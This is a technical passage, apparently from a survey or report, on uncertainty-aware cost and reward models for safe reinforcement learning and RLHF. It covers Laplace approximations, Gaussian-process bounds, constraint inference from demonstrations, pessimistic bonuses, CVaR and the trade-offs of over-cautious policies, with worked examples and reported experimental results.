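The predicted probability of harm rises with the standard deviation because the logistic function curves upward at this point. A true logit of −7 would lower the probability by only 1.7 percentage points, while a true logit of −1 would raise it by 25. After raters label 100 Swahili answers and find two harmful, the standard deviation drops to about 0.7 and the prediction to just under 3%.

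In effect, the formula gives each item its own temperature, which is 2.1 for the Swahili answers and almost exactly 1 for the English ones. It never changes the sign of a logit, so decisions at a 50% cut-off stay the same. Unlike ordinary temperature scaling, though, it can change the order of items.

Averaging over the posterior affects only some safety constraints. If a tenth of a policy's answers are in Swahili, its average predicted probability of harm rises from 1.8% to 2.9%. The average logit remains −4, so the uncertainty would not affect a limit on average cost, such as the one in Safe RLHF. RePO's penalty on positive costs would rise from almost 0 to an average of 0.13 for each Swahili answer.

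### Inputs far from the training data

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that this averaging prevents one kind of extreme overconfidence. They study networks made of ReLUs, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. If almost any input is multiplied by a large enough number, an ordinary ReLU network's confidence approaches 100%, even when the scaled input looks nothing like the training data. With a normal distribution on the weights, the logit's standard deviation grows along with the size of its mean, so the confidence approaches a limit below 100%. For example, a logit with a mean of −40 and a standard deviation of 30 gives a probability of harm of about 11%, while the mean alone gives practically zero.

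Modeling uncertainty in the last layer alone is enough for this result. In a two-dimensional example, Kristiadi and colleagues also show that temperature scaling leaves a network overconfident far from the data, while the Laplace versions are not.

The theorem guarantees only that confidence has a limit below 100%, which can still be 99.9%. In the theorem, moving away from the data means multiplying an input by a number, which has no obvious counterpart for text. The limit also depends on the prior variance, which engineers often tune after training. A larger variance lowers confidence everywhere, including on familiar items, where it can make the model underconfident. The 13% in the Swahili example depends on choosing a prior standard deviation of 3. With a standard deviation of 1, the same labels give about 3%.

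### Bayesian reward models

*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies the Laplace approximation to reward models fine-tuned with low-rank adapters (LoRA). LoRA freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. The paper's method, Laplace-LoRA, treats only these matrices as uncertain. The steps are the same as for the last layer, except that the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights replaces $\phi(x)$.

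They followed Gao and colleagues' design, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. Picking the best of all 12,500 corresponds to a KL divergence of 8.4 nats.

Averaging over the posterior leaves the mean reward unchanged, as it does the mean logit. Yang and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the variance or standard deviation from each reward before selecting a response, with multipliers from 1 to 10 in the main experiments. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score began to fall once the number of samples was large. The uncertainty penalty reduced this overoptimization. Ensembles clearly beat a single reward model, and adding the Laplace penalty to an ensemble helped further. Yang and colleagues plot the gold scores but don't give numbers for the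 size of the gains. They conclude that the method also works in reinforcement learning, but show no reinforcement learning results.

The result is encouraging but indirect evidence for cost models. A reward model learns only from comparisons, which don't determine the zero point of its scores, so part of a score's variance can come from uncertainty about that point. The zero point doesn't matter when choosing between two responses, but a safety limit depends on it. An uncertainty estimate that is good enough for choosing among responses may therefore not be good enough for enforcing a limit.

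*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) presents a reward model that infers a posterior over the reward from a few examples of someone's preferences, during use rather than training. The posterior has the same mathematical form as the prior, as in the Beta example, so the update is quick. A similar cost model could adapt to a new safety policy from a few labelled responses, though its uncertainty would need testing on that policy.

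### Gaussian-process costs

A Gaussian process puts the prior directly on the cost function instead of on a network's weights. The engineer chooses a kernel $k(y,y')$, which measures how similar two items are and therefore how closely their costs should agree. For observed costs $g$ at $n$ items, with $K$ the matrix of kernel values between those items and $k(y)$ the list of values between them and a new item $y$, the posterior mean and variance are

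$$\mu(y)=k(y)^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}g,\qquad s^2(y)=k(y,y)-k(y)^\top(K+\lambda I)^{-1}k(y),$$

where $\lambda$ reflects the noise in the observations. The variance is small near observed items and returns to its prior value far from them.

Under a smoothness assumption, the variance also yields an explicit error bound. Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, use a bound which holds for every item at once with probability at least $1-p$:

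$$|c(y)-\mu(y)|\le\beta\,s(y),\qquad \beta=1+\sqrt{2\big(\gamma+1+\ln(2/p)\big)} .$$

Here $c$ is the true cost and $\gamma$, the information gain, measures how much the observations could reveal about it. Their assumption is that the cost function has a norm of at most 1, where the norm grows as the function varies more sharply relative to the kernel. If every item has a kernel value of 1 with itself, this implies

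$$|c(y)-c(y')|\le\sqrt{2-2k(y,y')} ,$$

so the costs of two items with a similarity of 0.98 can differ by at most 0.2.

The bound is often too wide to be useful. If the system has observed one item 99 times, with $\lambda=1$, $s$ is 0.1 for that item. With $p=0.05$, $\beta$ is at least 4.7, so the error could be as large as 0.47. For an item with a similarity of 0.5 to the observed one, the bound is 4.1, although costs can only lie between −1 and 1.

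Smoothness is a natural assumption for robots, because moving a hand by a millimetre usually changes the danger only slightly. It is harder to defend for text, because changing one digit in a dosage can make good advice fatal. If the kernel gives the original and altered answers a similarity of 0.98, the bound rules out a large difference in cost before anyone has labelled either answer.

Wei and colleagues use the bound for exploration by subtracting $\beta s$ from the estimated cost, so unfamiliar actions look safer than their mean estimates and the system tries them. They prove that the average violation per episode then shrinks over time for common kernels, but only because the system commits violations early and learns from them. Those early violations are acceptable in a simulator. The next section covers adding the uncertainty to the cost instead. Wei and colleagues also assume that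 the system observes a noisy numerical cost after each action. With yes-or-no labels from raters, the formulas above no longer give the exact posterior, and an approximation such as Laplace is needed.

Gaussian processes can also represent constraints that nobody labels. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) fits a Gaussian process to demonstrations of a task, samples possible constraints from its posterior, and uses these samples to choose which demonstration to request next.

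### Constraints learned from demonstrations

A demonstration reveals a constraint when the demonstrator gives up reward for no other apparent reason. Suppose a robot can take a short route worth 5 points or a detour worth 3. The usual model of a demonstrator makes the probability of a route proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$ among the allowed routes. If both are allowed, the demonstrator takes the detour 12% of the time, and if the short route is forbidden, always. With a prior probability of 10% that it is forbidden, the posterior probability rises quickly:

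| Detours observed | Demonstrator as described | Less consistent demonstrator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 48% | 29% |
| 2 | 89% | 61% |
| 3 | 98% | 85% |

The last column assumes a demonstrator who weighs rewards half as strongly and so takes an unforced detour 27% of the time. The same evidence then leads to quite different conclusions. Places that a demonstrator has no reason to visit keep their prior probability of 10%, however many demonstrations there are.

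Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, apply this reasoning to whole environments. Their method estimates a posterior over which states are forbidden and how large the penalty is for entering them. It proposes a set of forbidden states, computes how a demonstrator would behave under those constraints, and weights the set by how well that behaviour matches the demonstrations. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that it identified constraints more accurately, and produced safer policies, than methods that return a single estimate. It can also learn from partial or imperfect demonstrations. But the number of possible sets doubles with every added state, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that researchers have mainly validated the method on discrete states.

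Recomputing behaviour for each proposed set is also slow. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) avoids this by having people rank groups of demonstrations, and reports more accurate estimates of constraints of varying severity than earlier methods gave. For continuous states, *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2023) trains a network to output a Beta distribution for how permissible each action is in each state.

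*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose a confidence level. A network compares a trajectory with each demonstration and outputs a Beta distribution over the share of people who would judge the trajectory safe. At 90% confidence, the method uses the distribution's 10th percentile, which the true share exceeds with 90% probability. For a Beta distribution with counts of 9 safe and 1 unsafe, the average is 90% but the method uses 77%. With counts of 90 and 10, the average is still 90% but the method uses about 86%, so more evidence loosens the constraint.

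The experiments covered five simulated robots and two highway-driving tasks, with each experiment repeated 50 times. At 70% confidence, the share of trajectories that violated the true constraint fell below 30% for every robot except a pendulum, on which every method failed. On one walking robot, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% lowered both violations and reward. At a fixed 80% confidence, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 300 raised the reward, and violations eventually fell below 20% in each case. An engineer can therefore keep collecting demonstrations until the policy performs well enough at the required confidence.

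However, the violation rates don't directly test the confidence level. A confidence of 70% means there is a 70% probability that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. If the learned constraint is too loose, the policy might violate the true one on every trajectory or on none. The method also assumes that demonstrators never make mistakes, and Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee compliance with the true constraint.

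Uncertainty-aware constraint inference, which Xu and Liu introduced in 2024, is designed to reduce epistemic uncertainty during training. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* explains, the method estimates this uncertainty by the mutual information from the previous section, randomly switching off parts of the network to imitate draws from the posterior. It penalizes the mutual information in training and adds artificial trajectories, marked feasible or infeasible, to fill gaps in the data. A generator produces these trajectories, so the drop in uncertainty is only as trustworthy as the generator. If it marks an unseen hazard as feasible, the model becomes more certain that the hazard is safe.

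### When the posterior is wrong

A posterior is misspecified if its assumptions exclude the true process that produced the labels. More data then narrows it without correcting the error. At the mislabelling rates used earlier, raters flag 5% of safe items and miss 20% of harmful ones. If the true harm rate is 2% and the model ignores these mistakes, 10,000 labels produce a 95% interval of roughly 6.0% to 7.0%. A posterior that included the two error rates as unknowns would correctly be wider, because these labels alone aren't enough to distinguish harm from false alarms.

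The posterior is also too narrow if it counts the same evidence repeatedly. If a response appears in four pairs, a Laplace approximation based on the Safe RLHF loss would treat its safety label as four independent labels, which alone would halve the standard deviation. Correlated labels for responses to the same prompt cause a milder version of the problem.

The Swahili answers had a high variance because one feature distinguished them from English. If the network mapped both languages to identical features, that uncertainty would be missed completely. The variance formula depends on an answer only through its features, so the Swahili answers would get the English standard deviation of 0.08 and a prediction of 1.8%, whatever the prior on the last layer. Treating the adapter weights as uncertain too may help, because two inputs with the same features can still have different gradients, but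 it isn't guaranteed to.

The Laplace approximation also describes only the neighbourhood of one solution. Two cost models might fit the labels equally well, one by recognizing dangerous instructions and the other by counting alarming words. An approximation centred on either one covers small variations of it but not the other. Combining Laplace with an ensemble helps if training finds both solutions and the formula for the combined variance includes the difference between their scores. Yang and colleagues treat the members' errors as independent and use the variance of their average, which is 0.2 for five members with variances of 1, however far apart their scores are. If the members are competing explanations of the labels, the total variance is their average variance plus the variance between their scores. If the variance between scores is 4, the total is 5.

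### Checking a posterior's calibration

A reliability diagram for the posterior predictive probabilities is a necessary check, but it tests only the averages. Suppose the cost model was trained without any answers in 40 languages, and its posterior gives each language a mean logit of −4 with a standard deviation of 3. If the posterior is right and the languages' errors are independent, the harm rate will average about 13% across languages, but about half of them will have rates below 1.8% and about six will have rates above 27%. If every language instead has a rate of 13%, the diagram will still look perfect, even though the posterior is wrong about how much the rates vary.

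Engineers can test for this by leaving whole groups out of training, such as languages, topics or families of jailbreaks. They then compute a 90% interval for each group's harm rate and count how many of the measured rates fall inside. The intervals must allow for sampling noise in the measured rates, and they must come from joint draws of the weights, because a model that is wrong about one Swahili answer is usually wrong about others. Random held-out items are a much easier test, since nearly all of them resemble something in the training set. If a policy is trained against the cost model, its outputs should be among the groups left out.

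Simulated labels can test the computation separately. An engineer draws weights from the prior, generates labels from them, fits the approximate posterior, and checks how often its 90% intervals contain the true values. If the rate is far from 90%, the approximation is probably inaccurate. The test provides no evidence about real raters, because the simulation uses the model's own assumptions.

Subramanian and colleagues checked calibration on 500 simulated trajectories for each robot, half of them feasible. Their method had a lower ECE than Liu et al.'s for four of the five robots and a similar one for the pendulum. ECE measures the calibration of the predicted probability that a trajectory is feasible, but not whether a constraint learned at a 70% confidence level is at least as strict as the true one 70% of the time. Testing this would require repeating the whole procedure with fresh demonstrations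 and counting how often it is. With 50 repetitions, the standard error of that proportion would be about 6.5 percentage points, small enough to distinguish 70% from 50% but not from 65%.

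## How should uncertainty tighten the safety constraint?

Pessimism accounts for a cost model's uncertainty in the safety constraint by replacing each estimated cost with a plausible upper value. The policy then has to stay within its limit even if the model has underestimated the harm.

Optimizing against a reward model favours responses whose rewards are overestimated, so a cautious method subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the score. Coste and colleagues, for example, used the variance between ensemble members as the penalty. A constrained policy benefits from underestimated costs, so the penalty should be added to the estimated cost. Subtracting it would make unfamiliar responses look safe, an effect Wei and colleagues wanted for exploration.

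Suppose $u(x,y)$ is at least as high as the true probability of harm $p(x,y)$ for every prompt and response. Then, for any policy $\pi$ that meets the limit $b$ on the upper values,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[p]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[u]\;\le\;b .$$

This holds however far training moves the policy from the reference policy, so the covariance between density ratios and residuals no longer matters. It is hard to find upper bounds that are high enough to be valid but low enough to allow a useful policy.

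### Rules for raising a cost

The simplest rule adds $k$ standard deviations of the members' predictions to their mean. Another takes the highest prediction in the ensemble. With a full posterior, an engineer can use a quantile, such as the value that the true probability has a 90% chance of being below. For the earlier ensemble whose five members predict 2%, 3%, 2%, 5% and 60%, and for five members that all predict 14.4%, the rules give:

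| Rule | Members split | Members agree |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.4% | 14.4% |
| Mean plus 1 standard deviation | 37% | 14.4% |
| Mean plus 2 standard deviations | 60% | 14.4% |
| Maximum | 60% | 14.4% |
| Mean plus 1 standard deviation, computed on logits | 24% | 14.4% |

The maximum of five numbers is at most two standard deviations above their mean, so $k=2$ is always at least as cautious as the maximum for an ensemble of this size. The maximum also becomes more cautious as the ensemble grows. If the predictions are independent draws from a normal distribution, the maximum lies about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean for two members, 1.0 for four and 1.4 for eight. Using logits keeps the result below 100%, whereas $k=4$ on probabilities would give the split ensemble 106%.

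Five ensemble members are too few to estimate a 90% quantile, but a posterior gives one directly. In the Swahili example, the logit had a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 3. Its 90% quantile is −0.16, which corresponds to a 46% probability of harm. Averaging over the posterior gives about 13%. For English answers, where the standard deviation is 0.08, the 90% quantile corresponds to a 2% probability of harm.

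Adding the bonus can change whether a policy meets the constraint. If the members agree on 1% for 95% of a policy's responses and split as above on the other 5%, the average prediction is 1.7%. It rises to 2.8% with $k=1$ and to 4% with the maximum, so a policy that met a 2% limit now fails. The bonus also changes what the policy learns, because the penalty on a response becomes $\lambda$ times its mean cost plus $\lambda k$ times the disagreement about it. If the constraint is slack and $\lambda$ falls to zero, this penalty disappears and no longer discourages responses on which the members disagree.

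Taking the maximum across ensemble members for each response and then averaging can give a higher estimate than averaging each member's predictions first and then taking the maximum. Suppose one member predicts 10% for medical answers and 0% for legal ones, another predicts the reverse, and the policy gives equal numbers of each. Each member's average is 5%, but the average of the per-response maximums is 10%. If one member is right about everything, the true rate is 5% and the per-response method doubles it. If each is right only where its prediction is higher, the true rate is 10%. Taking the maximum of the members' averages is less conservative, but it underestimates the true rate unless at least one member's average is at or above that rate.

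### Guarantees in tabular problems

In problems small enough to list every state and action, a bonus can come with a proof. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies an agent with $S$ states and $A$ actions that learns over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps each. The agent doesn't know the costs, the rewards or the transition probabilities (the chance of each next state). After each action it observes a noisy cost, whose true value lies between 0 and 1.

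If the system has taken an action in a given state and step $N$ times, the algorithm adds this bonus to the average observed cost:

$$R=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(HSAK/\delta)}{\max\{1,N\}}} .$$

With high probability, controlled by the parameter $\delta$, the result is at least the true cost for every state, action and step at once. With 20 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and 10,000 episodes, and $\delta$ small enough for a 95% guarantee of safety, the bonus is 0.47 after 100 visits and 0.1 after about 2,200.

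Even with correct upper bounds on the costs, errors in the transition probabilities can make the estimate of the expected total cost too low. Suppose a robot has the exact cost of each state: 0 for the road and 1 for the ditch. Its model gives a certain turn a 1% chance of ending in the ditch, but the true chance is 10%. The robot therefore underestimates the expected cost of the turn tenfold. To account for this, the algorithm adds another term, $U$, that is large enough to cover the effect of errors in the transition probabilities on the expected total cost.

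Yu and colleagues' algorithm, DOPE+, improves on an earlier algorithm, DOPE, by using a smaller $U$. DOPE multiplied the possible error in the transition probabilities by $2H$, as if all later costs in the episode could depend on it. But a transition error matters only if the possible next states lead to different later costs. Yu and colleagues show that the variances of those costs add up to at most $2H^2$ over an episode, compared with $H^3$ under the simple bound. This changes the main coefficient from $2H$ to $8\sqrt H$, which is smaller for episodes longer than 16 steps.

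The pessimistic costs are so high at first that no policy may satisfy the constraint. Yu and colleagues assume that the system starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost $\bar C_b$ is known and lies below the budget $\bar C$. It follows the baseline for a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{H^3S^2A}{(\bar C-\bar C_b)^2},$$

ignoring logarithms. After that it chooses the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those that meet the pessimistic constraint. The extra optimism about rewards compensates for the options that pessimism removes.

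With probability at least $1-14\delta$, every policy the system uses, from the first episode to the last, has an expected cost within the budget. Individual episodes can still exceed it. The regret, which is the total reward lost compared with the best allowed policy, grows for large $K$ at most in proportion to

$$\frac{H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}}{\bar C-\bar C_b}.$$

Since the total grows with $\sqrt K$, running four times as many episodes halves the average loss per episode. Halving the gap between the baseline's cost and the budget doubles this bound and quadruples the length of the initial phase.

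The constants in the theory are very large. One part of $U$ is at least $10^4H^2S^2(\ln(HSAK/\delta))^2$ divided by the number of visits. In Yu and colleagues' test, with 3 states, 30 steps and 200,000 episodes, that part would always exceed 100,000, although the true cost of an episode can't exceed 30. The test presumably used smaller constants. In it, DOPE+ never violated the constraint and had lower regret than DOPE.

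### Where neural cost models break the proof

A language model almost never gives the same long response twice, so the visit count would be 0 or 1 for nearly every response. A neural cost model has to infer the cost of a new response from similar ones, and visit counts don't measure how reliable that inference is. The proof also assumes that observed costs are right on average, but if raters wrongly flag 5% of safe responses, collecting more labels won't remove the error. The proof's guarantee holds for all states and actions at once, including those the optimizer picks because their costs look low, while an ensemble's spread has no such guarantee. The algorithm also finds its policy by solving a linear program exactly, whereas training a neural policy doesn't guarantee an exact solution.

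*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) extends the approach to robots with continuous states and actions. The cost function is known, but the outcome of each action is uncertain. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, adds a multiple of the dynamics model's uncertainty to the cost at each step. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following a cautious fallback policy. If the total reaches the budget, the fallback policy takes over immediately.

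Wendl and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode with high probability. The proof requires a fallback that is safe under every plausible model, normally distributed noise, and known limits on how sharply the dynamics, costs and uncertainty estimates can change. The model must also be "well-calibrated" in a much stronger sense than the one used for cost models. With high probability, the true dynamics must lie within a fixed number of standard deviations of the prediction at every state and action. Wendl and colleagues mention recalibration on data as a practical way to achieve this, but a held-out set can only test the states and actions it contains.

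The multiplier in the theorem is also very large. It is 9,900 with a discount of 0.99, 16 state dimensions, noise of 0.1, an interval of two standard deviations and a maximum cost of 1. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about ten times the maximum cost to a single step.

### Pessimism and risk aversion

A policy can look dangerous because engineers are unsure of its cost, or because they know that it occasionally ends very badly. Pessimism addresses the first problem and risk aversion the second. Risk aversion can apply even when the cost function is known perfectly, and more data doesn't make it less strict.

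The usual measure of risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. For a total cost $Z$ with a continuous distribution and quantile function $Q_Z$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\mathbb{E}\big[Z\;\big|\;Z\ge Q_Z(1-\alpha)\big].$$

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu et al., 2025) uses a maze with two routes and a cost limit of 5. The long route always costs 4. The short one costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which happens in 10% of episodes. The short route's average cost is 3.8, so it satisfies a constraint on average cost. Its average over the worst 5% of episodes is 20, so a CVaR constraint rules it out. Observing the guard for more episodes would not change this.

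Now suppose the constraint limits the average cost, but the guard's frequency is unknown. After ten trips without a guard, the 95% upper limit on that frequency is 26%. The short route's average cost could then be as high as 6.7, so a pessimistic system avoids it. After 20 trips without a guard, the limit falls to 14% and the cost is at most 4.5, so the system allows the route. A system can combine the two forms of caution by computing the CVaR of the cost at the pessimistic frequency.

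For a yes-or-no harm label, CVaR adds little. If 1% of responses are harmful, the worst 5% contain all of them, and their average is 20%. As long as the harm rate is below the tail fraction $\alpha$, limiting CVaR to $d$ is therefore the same as limiting the harm rate to $\alpha d$. CVaR makes a real difference with Safe RLHF's costs, which are logits. In an earlier example, 90% of responses had a cost of −10 and the rest had a cost of +5, so the average was −8.5 even though a tenth of the responses were dangerous. The CVaR for the worst 10% is +5.

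Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the new policy with a reference policy at every quantile. The new policy's costs are stochastically smaller if its median, its 99th percentile and every other quantile are no higher than the reference policy's. Exact dominance is a hard condition to train on, so RAD requires instead that

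$$\int_0^1\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa ,$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values with zero and $\kappa$ is the required improvement. In practice, the algorithm samples responses from both policies, scores them with the cost model and compares the empirical quantiles. It uses a smoothed version of this comparison, based on optimal transport, to obtain gradients for the policy.

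Chittepu and colleagues note that a large value of this integral doesn't prove dominance. Suppose 90% of the reference policy's responses have a cost of −5 and 10% have a cost of +2, while the new policy's costs are −10 and +5 in the same proportions. The safe responses contribute 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to the integral. The dangerous responses have become worse but contribute zero, so the new policy passes any requirement up to 4.5. RAD's weighted version can prevent this by weighting quantiles differently. With all the weight on the worst tenth, the integral is zero and the policy fails. Chittepu and colleagues show that suitable weights give control over a broad class of risk measures, including CVaR.

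In the reported experiments, RAD made responses less harmful than Safe RLHF did, both on BeaverTails prompts and on a separate set of harmful requests, while remaining competitive in helpfulness. But RAD computes every quantile from the cost model's scores. It is risk-averse about those scores but has no term for uncertainty in them. If the cost model gives a harmful response a cost of −10, RAD counts it among the safest, so extra weight on the worst tenth doesn't help.

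### Experiments with cost critics

Most experiments on pessimistic costs test cost critics for robots. A critic's errors come partly from predicting the future, so the results may not carry over to a classifier that judges one finished response.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) adds a safety check called Q-Barrier to a trained policy that adapts to new tasks from its history, without further training. Q-Barrier scores each candidate action by the highest estimate from four cost critics. If the score exceeds the remaining budget by $x$, Q-Barrier multiplies the action's weight by $e^{-x}$, so an overrun of 2 cuts the weight to 14% of its original value.

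On a simulated four-legged robot, the check reduced the average cost from 1.34 to 0.34 and raised the average return (the total reward per episode) from 248 to 324. In a dark-room navigation task, it reduced cost by 47% and raised return by 46%. In two other navigation tasks, costs with the check were higher than without it in the first episodes but lower later. On the HalfCheetah running robot, it reduced cost by 81% but also reduced return by 39%. Kwon and colleagues link this to large prediction errors in that environment, which may have made the check too strict.

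These comparisons test the whole check, so they don't show how much the maximum contributed. A separate diagnostic comes closer. It measures how often a critic's estimate is at least as high as the observed cost of the next step plus the critic's own discounted estimate of the cost after that:

| Task | Mean of four critics | Maximum of four critics |
|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Point robot | 93.2% | 89.8% |
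| Car | 78.6% | 89.8% |
| HalfCheetah | 72.8% | 70.5% |
| Four-legged robot | 88.6% | 89.9% |

Taking the maximum helped in three tasks and hurt slightly in two. It can hurt because it raises the estimate for the next step as well as the current one. The diagnostic also tests whether the critics are self-consistent, but critics that all miss the same hazard can pass it.

More members don't reliably help either. McCarthy and colleagues trained a risk-averse baseline, WCSAC, and their own extension of it, ORAC, with different numbers of cost critics. In a button-pressing task with a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst half of episodes, they measured:

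| Cost critics | WCSAC | ORAC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 14.6 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| 8 | 16.0 | 14.1 |

Neither column has a trend. Most entries come from four training runs with large differences between them, so the noise could hide a moderate effect. ORAC also lowers its cost estimates using the spread between critics in order to explore, so the comparison is weak evidence about how many critics a pessimistic constraint needs.

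In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) tested whether caution works better when it depends on uncertainty. A conservative safety critic biases its cost estimates upward everywhere. Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) multiplies the conservative term in the training loss by $\log(1+u)$ and doubles that term where the predicted cost is above average. The uncertainty $u$ has the same form as the Laplace variance in the previous section, with the gradient of the critic's output in place of the features.

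| Task and threshold | Conservative critic: reward | Conservative critic: cost | USC: reward | USC: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 (1) | 6.56 | 1.03 | 6.55 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 (5) | 8.65 | 5.28 | 8.84 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 5.48 | 5.57 | 6.38 | 6.01 |
| CarButton2 (5) | 6.45 | 6.49 | 7.69 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | −1.53 | 3.91 | 3.92 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 4.13 | 2.71 | 3.76 | 0.20 |

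USC had a lower average cost on five of the six tasks and a higher reward on four. Many of the differences are small compared with the variation between results, and USC's cost was still above the listed threshold on four tasks. Bethell and colleagues claim about 40% fewer safety violations in their summary but don't name the comparison. In their discussion of the results, they report a reduction of nearly 40% on CarButton1, where USC's cost was 6.01, compared with 9.50 for an agent with no safety constraint. On CarButton2, USC's cost was 39% lower than the same agent's, at 6.32 compared with 10.30. An ordinary safety critic had lower costs than USC on both tasks, at 5.96 and 4.04, but also lower rewards.

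### The price of pessimism

The most visible drawback of a stricter constraint is lost reward, as with HalfCheetah in Kwon and colleagues' tests. Some of this loss is unavoidable because a stricter constraint leaves fewer policies to choose from, but some comes from an inaccurate training signal. In CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues compared the slopes of each critic's cost estimates with the true slopes. The mean squared error was 0.58 for an ordinary critic, 1.95 for the uniformly conservative one, and 0.10 for USC. Uniform caution therefore made the training signal less accurate about which direction was safer.

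Tightening the constraint for uncertainty also makes a language model refuse some harmless requests. Chittepu and colleagues describe such refusals as a known effect of stronger harmlessness training. A cost model's training data usually include many refusals, and it gives them low scores with little uncertainty. A helpful answer on an unfamiliar subject has its estimated cost raised for uncertainty even if it is harmless. In the Swahili example, the 90% quantile is 46% for Swahili answers and 2% for English ones, although the mean logits are identical. A policy trained on those quantiles would learn to refuse people who write in Swahili, because raters labelled nothing in their language.

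A tightened constraint may also leave no feasible policy. Suppose the limit on the harm rate is 1%, and none of 100 labeled refusals is harmful. The 95% upper confidence bound on the refusals' harm rate is about 3%, so even a policy that always refuses fails the constraint. The multiplier $\lambda$ then keeps rising until helpfulness no longer affects training. Always refusing would satisfy the constraint if about 300 refusals were labeled and none was harmful.

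Pessimism can also prolong the uncertainty that caused it, because the policy avoids responses with uncertain costs and they don't appear in the next batch of labels. Risk aversion has a similar effect in control tasks. In the maze with a 10% chance of a guard, WCSAC learned to take the long route in only 30% of training runs. In the other runs, it often took neither route. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that it overestimated the long route's cost and then explored too little to correct the estimate.

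### Exploring and labelling under pessimism

One remedy is to collect data with a different policy from the one that must meet the constraint. ORAC chooses exploratory actions using optimistic estimates of both reward and cost. The cost estimate is the critics' mean minus a multiple of their standard deviation. A KL limit keeps the exploratory actions close to the current policy's, and the current policy still trains on a risk-averse constraint. In the maze, this raised the share of runs that found the long route from 30% to 80%, and from 60% to 100% when the chance of a guard was 15%.

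The amount of optimism needs tuning. In the button-pressing task, ORAC's average cost in the worst half of episodes was 14.3 when it subtracted 0.5 standard deviations, 9.6 when it subtracted 1 and 10.3 when it subtracted 1.5. McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that the method aims for a safe final policy and doesn't guarantee safe exploration. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Spaan and Kooij, 2026) bounds the cost of exploring by adjusting how far exploratory actions may stray, and reports controlled costs during data collection in driving and navigation tasks. SOOPER is stricter because it explores unsafe behaviour only inside its learned simulator and switches to the fallback policy in the real world.

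This problem is easier to solve for language models, because an engineer can generate Swahili answers in a test environment and show them to raters without sending them to any user. With the 100 labels from the earlier example, two of them harmful, the 90% quantile for Swahili falls from 46% to about 5%. When raters can safely read and judge the responses, collecting labels is therefore usually a better way to handle epistemic uncertainty than a permanent penalty. A robot often has to enter a state before anyone can learn that state's cost, which is why work on exploration comes mainly from control.

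Results from methods that reduce uncertainty without new labels need more careful interpretation. USC finds the inputs where it is most uncertain and gives them artificial costs interpolated from confident neighbours. Without this step, its average cost was higher on all six tasks. But if a narrow hazard lies between two safe neighbours, interpolation trains the critic to treat the hazard as safe and removes the high uncertainty that would have served as a warning.

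### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

If all members of an ensemble assign a harmful response a 2% probability of harm, the uncertainty bonus is zero for any $k$. Changing $k$ rescales the uncertainty estimate, much as a temperature rescales logits, and neither can separate responses with the same model outputs. Training that penalizes disagreement leaves these shared errors in place.

Even when the standard deviation is correct, a margin of $k$ standard deviations guarantees less than people often assume. If the error is normally distributed, the true value lies more than two standard deviations above the mean only 2.3% of the time. For other distributions with the same mean and standard deviation, this can be as high as $1/(1+k^2)$, which is 20% for $k=2$.

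The two invented ensembles from the section on disagreement show how a plausible choice of $k$ can fail. They make identical predictions for 1,000 responses, and both underestimate harm, but in different places. Suppose the average standard deviation is 1 percentage point in the low-disagreement group and 10 in the other:

| Group | Average prediction | Harmful, ensemble A | Harmful, ensemble B | Upper value with $k=1.43$ |
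|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 with low disagreement | 3% | 3% | 8% | 4.4% |
| 200 with high disagreement | 10% | 30% | 10% | 24% |
| All 1,000 | 4.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% | 8.4% |

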